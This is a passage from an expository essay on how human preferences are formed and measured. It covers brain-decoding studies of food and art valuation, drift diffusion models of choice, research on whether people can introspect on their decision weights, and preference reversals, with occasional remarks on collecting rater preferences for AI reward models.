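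The researchers then tried to decode the same four nutrients from brain activity. For each nutrient, they trained a classifier to tell from the pattern of activity across many voxels whether someone was looking at a food they considered high or low in that nutrient. They trained it on three of the four scanning sessions and tested it on the fourth. In the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the part further from the midline, the classifiers beat chance for all four nutrients, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.015. In the medial part they did not beat chance for any of them, but a similar classifier could tell from activity there whether the person valued the food highly. Activity in the medial part was also more strongly linked to activity in the nutrient areas while people were valuing the food. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the lateral part represents the nutrients and the medial part combines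 them.

Decoding shows that a region contains information, but not that the brain uses it to reach a judgement. In the same study, the classifier could also decode all four nutrients from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of vision, presumably because fatty foods tend to look different from fruit. It could also decode sugar from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, even though adding sugar to the best formula did not improve its predictions. To show that the brain uses its nutrient signals, researchers would need to disrupt them and see whether the bids changed as the formula predicts.

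### Features in paintings

People value paintings as well as food, including paintings they have never seen before. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) asked whether these judgements also involve weighted features. They built on their 2021 study, in which they predicted how much individuals would like paintings and photographs. For the 2023 study, they scanned six people over four days while each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3. Six is very few people, but each gave enough ratings for the researchers to test them separately.

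Iigaya and colleagues' model used both low-level and high-level features. Software measured the low-level features, such as the hue and brightness of the whole picture and of its parts. Thirteen people with experience of art rated the four high-level features: whether a painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotion. The researchers then fitted a separate set of feature weights for each participant. For every participant, the model predicted ratings of paintings left out of the fitting better than chance (p < 0.001). The researchers assumed that each person's weights stayed the same from painting to painting, so this result is not evidence that they do.

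Brain scans showed that early visual areas mostly tracked the low-level features, while later areas tracked the high-level ones more strongly. The parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex also tracked features, and the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the overall rating. This is the same general pattern as with the T-shirts and the foods.

But Iigaya and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to predict the ratings, without specifying which features it should use, and it did about as well as the weighted sum. They could decode the low-level features best from its early layers and the high-level ones best from its deeper layers. They take this as a sign that such features arise naturally in any system that learns to see. If so, finding a feature such as "abstract or concrete" in someone's brain activity is only modest evidence that it affects their taste, because the brain might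 represent it anyway to recognise objects.

More recent work has tested whether such features carry over from one person to another. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used visual features to predict how beautiful people found two films, *Home* and the artistic film *Loving Vincent*, from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers also predicted the ratings of others, though less well for *Loving Vincent*. In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, O'Doherty acknowledges that the 2021 model missed parts of taste that are unique to each person. He suggests that these may come from what a painting means to someone or from their past experiences. An AI system meant to model a particular person would need to capture those parts.

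### How a comparison unfolds

Once the brain has a value for each of two options, it still has to compare them. A renter might score flat A at 0.62 and flat B at 0.64. In the drift diffusion model, the renter starts with a tally of zero. At each moment, the renter gets a noisy impression of how much better B is than A, perhaps by remembering a sunny kitchen or a busy road, and adds it to the tally. The renter chooses B if the tally reaches a threshold of +a, and A if it reaches −a. The tally fluctuates, but because B has the higher score, it moves towards +a on average, at a speed called the drift. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* reports that models of this type explain both what people choose and how long they take.

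This process leads back to the logistic choice rule. If the drift is k(u(B) − u(A)) and σ² measures how quickly noise builds up in the tally, then

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ka/σ²)(u(B) − u(A))))

The number b in the logistic rule, which sets how closely choices follow scores, is therefore 2ka/σ². It depends on how strongly a difference in value moves the tally (k), how much evidence the renter demands (a) and how noisy the impressions are (σ). With b = 10, the renter picks flat B 55% of the time. Doubling the threshold a would raise that to 60%, but the renter would take about four times as long to choose between flats this similar. Doubling k would have the same effect on the choices without the delay. Response times can therefore distinguish a cautious chooser from one who responds strongly to differences, even when their choices are the same.

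### Where people look

Krajbich and colleagues added gaze to this model in 2010. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes their experiment, in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between two of them at a time. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both the same.

In the resulting model, called the attentional drift diffusion model, the option someone is looking at counts at its full value, and the value of the other is multiplied by θ, a number between 0 and 1. While the renter looks at A, the drift is proportional to θu(B) − u(A). While the renter looks at B, it is proportional to u(B) − θu(A). If θ is 0.5, the tally moves towards A at a rate of 0.30 during looks at A and towards B at a rate of 0.33 during looks at B. A renter who divides their time equally will lean slightly towards B,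 but one who spends more than about 52% of the time looking at A will lean towards A, even though the flats and the renter's weights are the same.

*Fixation patterns in simple choice* notes that people choose unpleasant items less often when they look at them longer. The model can explain this, because looking at something bad makes its badness count in full. People may also look longer at things they already prefer, but that can't explain this result. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, changed where people directed their attention and found that this biased their choices as the model predicts. Their tasks involved perceptual judgements rather than preferences, but *An uncertainty-based model* cites evidence that gaze directly affects value-based choices too.

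These results suggest that a fixed weight is more like an average. If the renter spends 60% of the time on A, the model in effect multiplies A's attributes by 0.8 and B's by 0.7. A weight of 0.5 on size then works like 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B. Attention could also shift between attributes. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* describes people as retrieving and combining the attribute values of whatever they are attending to. If so, someone studying a floor plan may give size more influence than someone looking at a photograph of the windows.

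If attention varied randomly, a researcher with data on enough choices could still estimate the average weights. But a website that always opens with a large photograph of the living room will draw attention to that room every time, and the fitted weights will partly reflect the website's design. They may then fail to predict what the same renter chooses after visiting the flats in person. A model could include gaze as another component, but most choices come with no record of where the person looked.

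### Components that people can't report

Participants in the experiments on T-shirts and nutrients could rate the attributes when asked. In a 2014 experiment, people bid for foods and estimated their calorie content. Their bids were more closely related to the true calorie content than to their estimates. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a review, reports that vmPFC activity was also associated with actual calories but not with perceived ones. The participants' valuations apparently reflected information about calories that they couldn't state.

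That finding doesn't necessarily mean the brain counts calories. People may have learned from past meals which foods are filling, or may respond to richness or taste, which tend to go with calories. Someone who said "I bid more for it because it's rich" could then be right about the richness even if they misjudged the calories. The finding also conflicts with an experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, in which neither estimated nor actual calories predicted the size of people's bids. The two studies may disagree because they used different foods, and until someone explains the disagreement, calories are a shaky example of a hidden component.

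Interactions between nutrients may be even harder to notice. According to *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) found that people value fat and carbohydrate together more than the sum of the two would predict. To capture this, a formula needs a third term that multiplies fat by carbohydrate. Someone could correctly describe how much they like each nutrient and still leave out that term, because it shows up only when foods containing both are compared with foods containing just one. The same term would not suit everyone, since Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the interaction in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity.

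### Where the weights might come from

The experiments make it plausible that the brain forms some judgements about food and pictures, at least roughly, by combining simpler components. They provide much less evidence about why people come to care about honesty or privacy. People who work on AI alignment have proposed two hypotheses about this, but both go well beyond what the scans show.

According to the first, most human values are concepts that people learn through language. The brain builds a model of the world largely by predicting what it will see and hear, including what other people will say. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "fair" and "decent", end up close together in that model. A separate system that learns from rewards attaches good or bad feelings to some concepts, and these feelings spread to nearby concepts. If people keep hearing a policy mentioned alongside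 "freedom", they may warm to it without considering any new argument. Basic drives such as hunger dominate when needs are pressing, and the learned concepts dominate otherwise. This would explain why people's values often conflict, since the associations need not be consistent. It would also mean that an AI trained on human writing could learn much the same concepts.

The T-shirt experiment supports this idea a little, because what the words meant affected people's ratings more than how the words looked. But the participants also liked some of the designs better than others before they could read them. Monkeys have no language, yet *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources* found that they traded fat and sugar against the amount of food on offer in stable ways. Each monkey had its own pattern, which predicted its choices in later sessions and with new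 flavours. A defender could reasonably reply that food is a basic drive and that the hypothesis concerns more abstract values, but this leaves out many everyday preferences, including much of why someone might want a quiet flat. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can attribute to a drive any preference that doesn't depend on language.

The second hypothesis, shard theory, treats a person's values as many learned desires that become active in different situations, rather than as one fixed set of weights. A renter's desire for quiet might hardly matter at a Sunday viewing but dominate when a lorry goes past. Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, said on the podcast AXRP that he thinks values affect both which plans come to mind and which plan a person prefers when comparing them. For example, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning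 building imagine firefighters rescuing her, not an explosion throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out. The theory fits the finding that instructions can change which attributes the vmPFC tracks, but so would an additive model whose weights depend on the situation. Pope also warns against taking introspection literally, because people can't introspect on the learning that shaped their desires.

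Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that plans also come to mind because they are familiar or easy, which has little to do with values in the sense that matters for AI alignment. Pope replied that values are distinguished partly by endorsement, both from other people and from the person on reflection. Someone who is better at programming in Python than in JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but would want to remain a good person. This answers Filan's objection by adding endorsement to the theory. If a learned desire counts as a value only when the person endorses it, then identifying someone's values would require knowing which of their learned desires they endorse, and endorsing a desire is itself a judgement that needs explaining.

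## Do people know what moved their choices?

If preference judgements have components, the easiest way to find them would be to ask people. Most of us can say why we took a job, moved house or picked a detergent, and social scientists have collected such answers for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that these answers usually don't come from introspection. In their view, people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

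Researchers are still arguing about this paper nearly fifty years later. Some dispute what its experiments showed, and others have run new experiments in which people described their own choices much more accurately.

### Stockings and a teacher's accent

In the best known of the experiments, an interviewer in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson hadn't expected the effect; they had been trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people through the smell of the clothes.

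In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these three qualities attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

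The halo effect is awkward for the additive model because the students' overall liking of the teacher shaped their ratings of his attributes. A researcher who used regression to predict liking from those ratings alone would probably have found a large weight on accent. That weight would have matched how students in the cold group explained their own judgements, but both the weight and the explanation would have been wrong. Nisbett and Wilson could tell which way the effect ran only because they had changed the teacher's manner and kept his accent the same.

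People also reported influences that seemed to make no difference. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the impact. In a similar experiment, the noise of a power saw in the corridor had no detectable effect on how viewers rated a film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people explained choices they had never made.

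### Comparing people with outsiders

Mistakes like these don't reveal where people's answers come from, so Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's reports about themselves with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic results, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then estimated how much the details had affected each judgement. The outsiders never saw the file and instead answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their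 liking for that person.

Nisbett and Bellows then averaged the readers' estimates and compared these averages with the outsiders' average answers and with each detail's true effect, which was the difference the detail made to the average rating.

| Judgement | Readers' estimates and true effects (correlation) | Readers' estimates and outsiders' answers (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
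| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and there the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson argue that everyone in a culture learns what counts as a sign of intelligence, so anyone can give the right answer without introspecting. They concluded that a correct report shows that someone is aware of an influence only if it is also more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows only the general situation.

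The correlations are uncertain because each one compares just five pairs of averages, so a single detail could change it a great deal. If the five details were a random sample of possible influences, a correlation of −0.31 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. Smith and Miller (1978), in their reply *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argued that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job application data, they found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them.

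Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position impossible to refute and never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The comparison with outsiders partly answers the first objection, because people could have been more accurate than the outsiders and weren't. But Nisbett and Wilson also wrote that when people are more accurate, it is because they know private facts, such as what they were paying attention to, and not because they observe the process itself. That makes it hard to imagine a result they would have accepted as evidence of introspection.

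Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. A detail such as position might have affected a choice without being its main cause, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that their experiments couldn't show that people are never accurate. To show that, researchers would have to try, for example, interrupting people mid-decision or telling them beforehand to pay careful attention to how they were thinking.

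### What counts as the cause of a choice

Several critics think the interviewer asked the stocking shoppers about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, the shopper ends up with the one on the far right. The shopper compares quality at every step, and position matters only because it sets the order. Newell and Shanks think that claiming position unconsciously influenced the shopper is as odd as claiming the day of the week unconsciously influenced someone who views one flat a day and takes Thursday's. To show an unconscious influence, the interviewer would have needed shoppers to deny comparing the pairs in order, but never asked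 them about it.

This rule can't be the whole explanation, because some people chose the pair on the far left. "Quality" may correctly describe what the shopper cares about, but it doesn't help predict which pair they will take, because the pairs don't differ in quality. Developers who train a reward model on side-by-side comparisons need to know both what raters care about and what predicts their choices, since any habit of favouring the answer on the right would end up in the data along with the raters' preferences.

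*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, takes the criticism further, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper might know that she was comparing one pair with the next without knowing what made her favour the last one. The article also argues that sceptics conflate introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. The distinction is reasonable, but it defends introspection by narrowing what it covers. When survey researchers or AI companies ask people why they preferred something, they are asking about causes, and they are asking after the decision.

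In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of when to believe what people say about their own thinking. According to the theory, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Other thoughts can push it out within seconds, so the best reports come from people who think aloud as they work or answer immediately afterwards. If people never attended to something, or have since forgotten it, they have to infer an answer when asked about it. They also have little to report about steps that practice has made automatic.

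When researchers met these conditions, people's reports matched their behaviour closely. In one experiment, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. People can explain how they sorted cards much more easily than they can explain their taste in films, though, because they have to keep a sorting rule in mind to follow it.

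Ericsson and Simon found that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from situations in which their own theory predicted bad reports. In one experiment, researchers asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average. A person can answer that with a guess, without trying to remember what they were thinking. Other experiments compared groups that had each seen a different version of the material. A student who read the Updike extract that included the messy crib couldn't remember how reading it differed from reading the shorter version, because they had never compared the two.

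Both sides also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord. This didn't help anyone solve the problem, but they all credited it instead of the swinging cord. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that even the correct reports were guesses. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate step to remember.

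The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, how they evaluate things and what they plan. Ericsson and Simon replied that their theory predicts people can report exactly these things. It is less clear whether people can report how much weight they give each factor. A renter can notice thinking "too dark" and turning a flat down, but would have to infer a weight of 0.3 on light from many such moments, because the weight itself is never a conscious thought.

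### Stated weights and fitted weights

Hoffman had judges divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used, to show how much weight they gave each one, and later researchers on self-insight also asked people to state their weights. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the results and reported serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements. According to Newell and Shanks, people tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the correlation between stated and fitted weights was only 0.34. The brokers had eight pieces of information about each stock, and each of the eight was the most important according to at least one broker.

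Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost every study in the review had found at least some match between stated and fitted weights. They knew of almost no other evidence that people could be accurate at all. But they suspected that clinicians and stockbrokers were repeating what they had learned in training. They suggested asking a broker for weights before the task, or what weights a neighbouring broker would use. If those answers predicted the broker's fitted weights as well as the broker's own report did, the report wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

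In two articles from 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people an array of possible sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own. People did this far better than earlier research would suggest, even though the weights they stated in the same studies matched their fitted weights no better than usual.

Harries and colleagues tried the same approach with family doctors in 2000. The doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 invented patients, each described by 13 cues such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own and the others from doctors in the same study, and chose the three that seemed most like their own. Their choices included the right chart 48% of the time, while guessing would have done so 25% of the time. This partly answers Nisbett and Wilson, because knowing what medical schools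 teach wouldn't help a doctor tell their own chart from a colleague's. But the doctors could have recognised their charts by remembering how they usually prescribe, without any introspection.

Newell and Shanks suggest several reasons why stated weights might make people look less self-aware than they are. People state each weight once, often after hundreds of judgements, while a regression uses all of the judgements. A doctor asked how important blood pressure is may say how well it predicts disease rather than how much it affected the prescriptions. A stockbroker who says earnings matter most may be thinking of the full range of stocks in the market, while the fitted weight reflects only those in the experiment.

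Stated and fitted weights can also differ because researchers invent cases with uncorrelated cues. Since being overweight and having high blood pressure usually go together, a doctor may treat them as interchangeable, relying on one for some patients and the other for the rest. A regression will then give each a moderate weight, while the doctor sincerely says both are very important. Consistent with this, Reilly and Doherty found a closer match between stated and fitted weights when they left the natural correlations in place.

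Still, when Reilly and Doherty used both stated and fitted weights to predict new judgements, the fitted weights did better for almost everyone, so people's judgements contained something that their stated weights left out. Better questions may recover part of it. In 2000, Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of them, the methods identified in the interviews predicted their judgements better than fitted weights did. In 2006, Lagnado and colleagues had people rate how much they relied on each cue every time they made a prediction, and these ratings correlated strongly with weights fitted to the same people's predictions. This is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which suggests that people report more accurately when asked sooner.

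### Nine attributes and a hundred choices

Most of these studies tested judgements that have a correct answer. Morris and colleagues studied preferences, in the experiments on homes and films that also showed how common shortcuts are. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three versions. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table of nine attributes. For homes these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and for films they included plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to encourage them to read the table. The homes were imaginary, but people who chose between films later had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. At the start, the researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

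Morris and colleagues then worked out which of six methods best fitted each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the others used one or more shortcuts. A renter might decide by a single attribute, give some attributes equal weight and ignore the rest, or note only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Earlier research on preferences had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so it may have misjudged people who correctly described a shortcut.

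Finally, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
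| Each person's three most heavily weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. On average, they predicted 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

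Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve. About half the people choosing between homes used a single attribute, and they only had to name it to get a correlation of 1. Only about 15% of those choosing between films did this, which is probably one reason their average correlation was lower. But the correlations stay high when these people are left out. They also stay high when the comparison covers only the attributes that mattered most to each person, so people weren't just recognising which attributes they had ignored.

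Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% named their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The decision scientists were right on this point, predicting 36% for homes. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't. Some of the apparent errors may come from how methods were inferred from choices, rather than from the reports, because different methods often lead to the same choices. Even so, a renter can probably say more accurately which attributes matter to them than how they combine them.

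To test for introspection, the researchers had outsiders guess each person's weights and method from the same choices, and paid them more for better guesses. This was a tougher comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the outsiders saw the actual choices and not just a general description. They did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. But the people who had made the choices did better, at 0.80 and 0.57, without being paid for accuracy. They were also 24 to 35% more likely than the outsiders to name the whole method correctly.

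Morris and colleagues found two signs that this advantage didn't come from other private knowledge, such as memories of looking for a flat. Outsiders who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other outsiders, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate than those with less. They consider introspection the most plausible explanation but don't claim to have ruled out the alternatives.

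Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither a reasoning test nor questionnaires about how reflective and insightful people thought they were predicted who would be accurate. An AI developer therefore couldn't find reliable raters just by asking people how well they know themselves. Few people have much to hide about kitchens or cinematography, and accuracy may be lower in choices where the truth is embarrassing, for example if someone's choice of flatmate depends on ethnicity. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe the motive to avoid such truths as the most commonly cited reason why people don't know themselves better.

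A computer with enough well-designed choices can estimate a person's weights without these reports. The fitted weights, which the researchers treated as the truth, came from the same 100 choices that the outsiders saw. The outsiders did worse because people are bad at doing regressions in their heads. Reports are more likely to be useful when there are few choices, or when the choices can't separate two attributes, as in a city where the large flats are nearly always the bright ones.

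### A shorter test, and a test of biases

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a shorter test called Knowledge of Weights. In the house-buying version, people make 14 choices, each among three houses that differ in six attributes. They then report the weight they gave each attribute, both on a scale from 1 to 9 and as percentages that add up to 100. The instructions tell them to think back to the choices they just made, not to say how important the attributes seem now. The test can also handle preferences that rise and then fall, such as wanting a house neither too small nor too large.

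In their first study, 239 people took the test twice, a day or two apart, and Cash and Oppenheimer found that it measured self-knowledge reliably. In the second, they found similar results for four different kinds of decision. In the third, people who scored higher on some of the measures were more satisfied with choices they made. Cash and Oppenheimer call this evidence suggestive, and give an example of how self-knowledge might lead to more satisfying choices. A car buyer who tells the salesman that off-road driving matters most to them, when fuel economy actually matters most, may buy a Jeep and regret it every time they fill the tank.

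Fourteen choices are few for estimating one person's preferences, since a full description needs 24 separate numbers when each of the six attributes has five possible levels. The statistical method makes up for this by using data from the other participants, which pulls each person's estimated weights towards the average. Someone who just reports typical weights could therefore seem more self-aware than they are. Long tests may also distort the results. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards deciding by a single attribute. They were criticising the classic studies, but the same effect could also partly explain why so many people in Morris and colleagues' study chose between homes by a single attribute.

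Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, returned to the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson had studied. They gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect and the attraction effect, then asked them whether and how each bias had affected them. The reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.3 to 0.45 across the tasks, and many people were almost perfectly accurate. So people have some awareness of these influences, but their reports account for only about 9 to 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected them. The researchers also knew which biases to ask about, and they couldn't have asked about an influence they hadn't thought of.

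### Why the findings differ

In the experiments with homes and films, the researchers told people what the components were, listing nine attributes in the table and the same nine in the questions afterwards. Position could have affected these choices too, but Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options. A participant's bias towards the home on the left would have appeared as inconsistency in the fitted model, and the participant would not have been asked about it. The stocking shoppers had to explain a choice in which all the listed attributes were equal and only an unlisted influence was left. A person could easily do well on the first task and badly on the second.

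Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also didn't know that anyone would ask them to explain their choices, whereas Morris and colleagues told people to watch how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their results didn't cover people who were alert to their own thinking, so the newer experiments tested a case they had left open and didn't contradict them. But the high correlations may not apply to people who weren't told to watch their choices, such as someone who spends an afternoon comparing chatbot answers and is only then asked what they were looking for.

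The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, which can prove that something influenced some people without identifying them. In one of their experiments, 81 men memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning a relevant pair doubled the share of men who gave the target answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. So about half of the men who gave a target answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway. If one of them said he chose Tide because his mother used it, he may well have been right. The pair influenced the other half, but hardly anyone mentioned it, so some of the men must have been wrong about their reasons, though the experiment can't show which ones.

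The same problem affects the experiments in which people reported an influence that researchers didn't find. The description of the messy crib may have made the extract more moving for some readers and less so for others, leaving the average unchanged. If so, a reader who said it added to the impact could have been right. With 100 choices from the same person, researchers can estimate what mattered to that person and check the person's report against the estimate.

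For an AI developer, this suggests asking raters, soon after they choose, about attributes they can see and name, such as accuracy or tone. The developer could test for other influences, for example by swapping the order of two answers to see whether the choice changes.

Neither method would necessarily catch a halo effect. In the experiments with homes, the table stated how good each kitchen was, so participants couldn't talk themselves into thinking it was better. A renter looking at a real kitchen has no rating to go by. If they already want the flat, they may see its kitchen as better than it is, and then say that the kitchen counted for a lot. The stated weight might match the fitted weight perfectly, even though the renter's opinion of the kitchen came partly from wanting the flat.

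## Does a preference exist before someone asks for it?

A renter who wrongly explains why they prefer one flat may still have preferred it before anyone asked. But some psychologists think people often have no ranking of the options in mind and work one out only when somebody asks. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sided with the third, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. His claim doesn't obviously cover familiar choices, such as ordering the same coffee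 every morning for twenty years.

If people have a ranking in mind, equivalent ways of asking should give the same answer. Slovic compares this to weighing two stones. The same stone will turn out heavier whether we put them on opposite sides of a balance or weigh them one at a time on a scale. Decision researchers call this property procedure invariance, and have spent more than fifty years finding cases where preferences seem to lack it.

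### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between two bets and later bid for each one separately. They then repeated the experiment with gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents.

| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
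| Chance of winning | 11 in 12 | 2 in 12 |
| Chips won | 12 | 79 |
| Chips lost otherwise | 24 | 5 |
| Average result | 9 chips gained | 9 chips gained |

The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. So did 87% of those who had chosen the likely bet, a pattern called preference reversal. A gambler who wants at least 15 chips for the long shot and 10 for the likely bet seems to value the long shot more, yet would rather play the likely bet.

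The transcript of an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how firmly someone can prefer one bet while putting a higher price on another. On all three occasions, a student had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. When he bid for each bet three times, he had bid 400 every time for the likely bet, and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot.

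Lichtenstein showed him how this could lose him points. He agreed to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the likely bet, which he preferred, and sell that for 401. This left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could have repeated the trades. He saw the problem but couldn't find a solution he believed in. Cutting his bid for the long shot to 399 would only make him "look rational", because he wouldn't really sell it for that. He also wouldn't be happier playing the long shot.

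Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people for careful answers, among other precautions, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, only reduced them by letting people watch the bets being played first. The usual reversals were still more common than the opposite kind.

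### How the question changes the weights

Slovic's main explanation is that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. People naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

A simplified additive model of the student's bets shows how this could work. Suppose he rates each bet from 0 to 1 on its chance of winning and on its prize. The likely bet gets 0.97 for chance and 0.25 for prize, and the long shot gets 0.31 for chance and 1.00 for prize.

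| | Weight on chance | Weight on prize | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pricing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The attributes and their ratings are the same in both rows, but the weights have changed, and so has the winner.

Slovic and his colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. In one experiment, they also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals came from people whose choices were circular. In most of the others, people overpriced the long shot. They might say it was worth 15 chips, then take 12 in cash instead of the bet. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, which don't share units with a price, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

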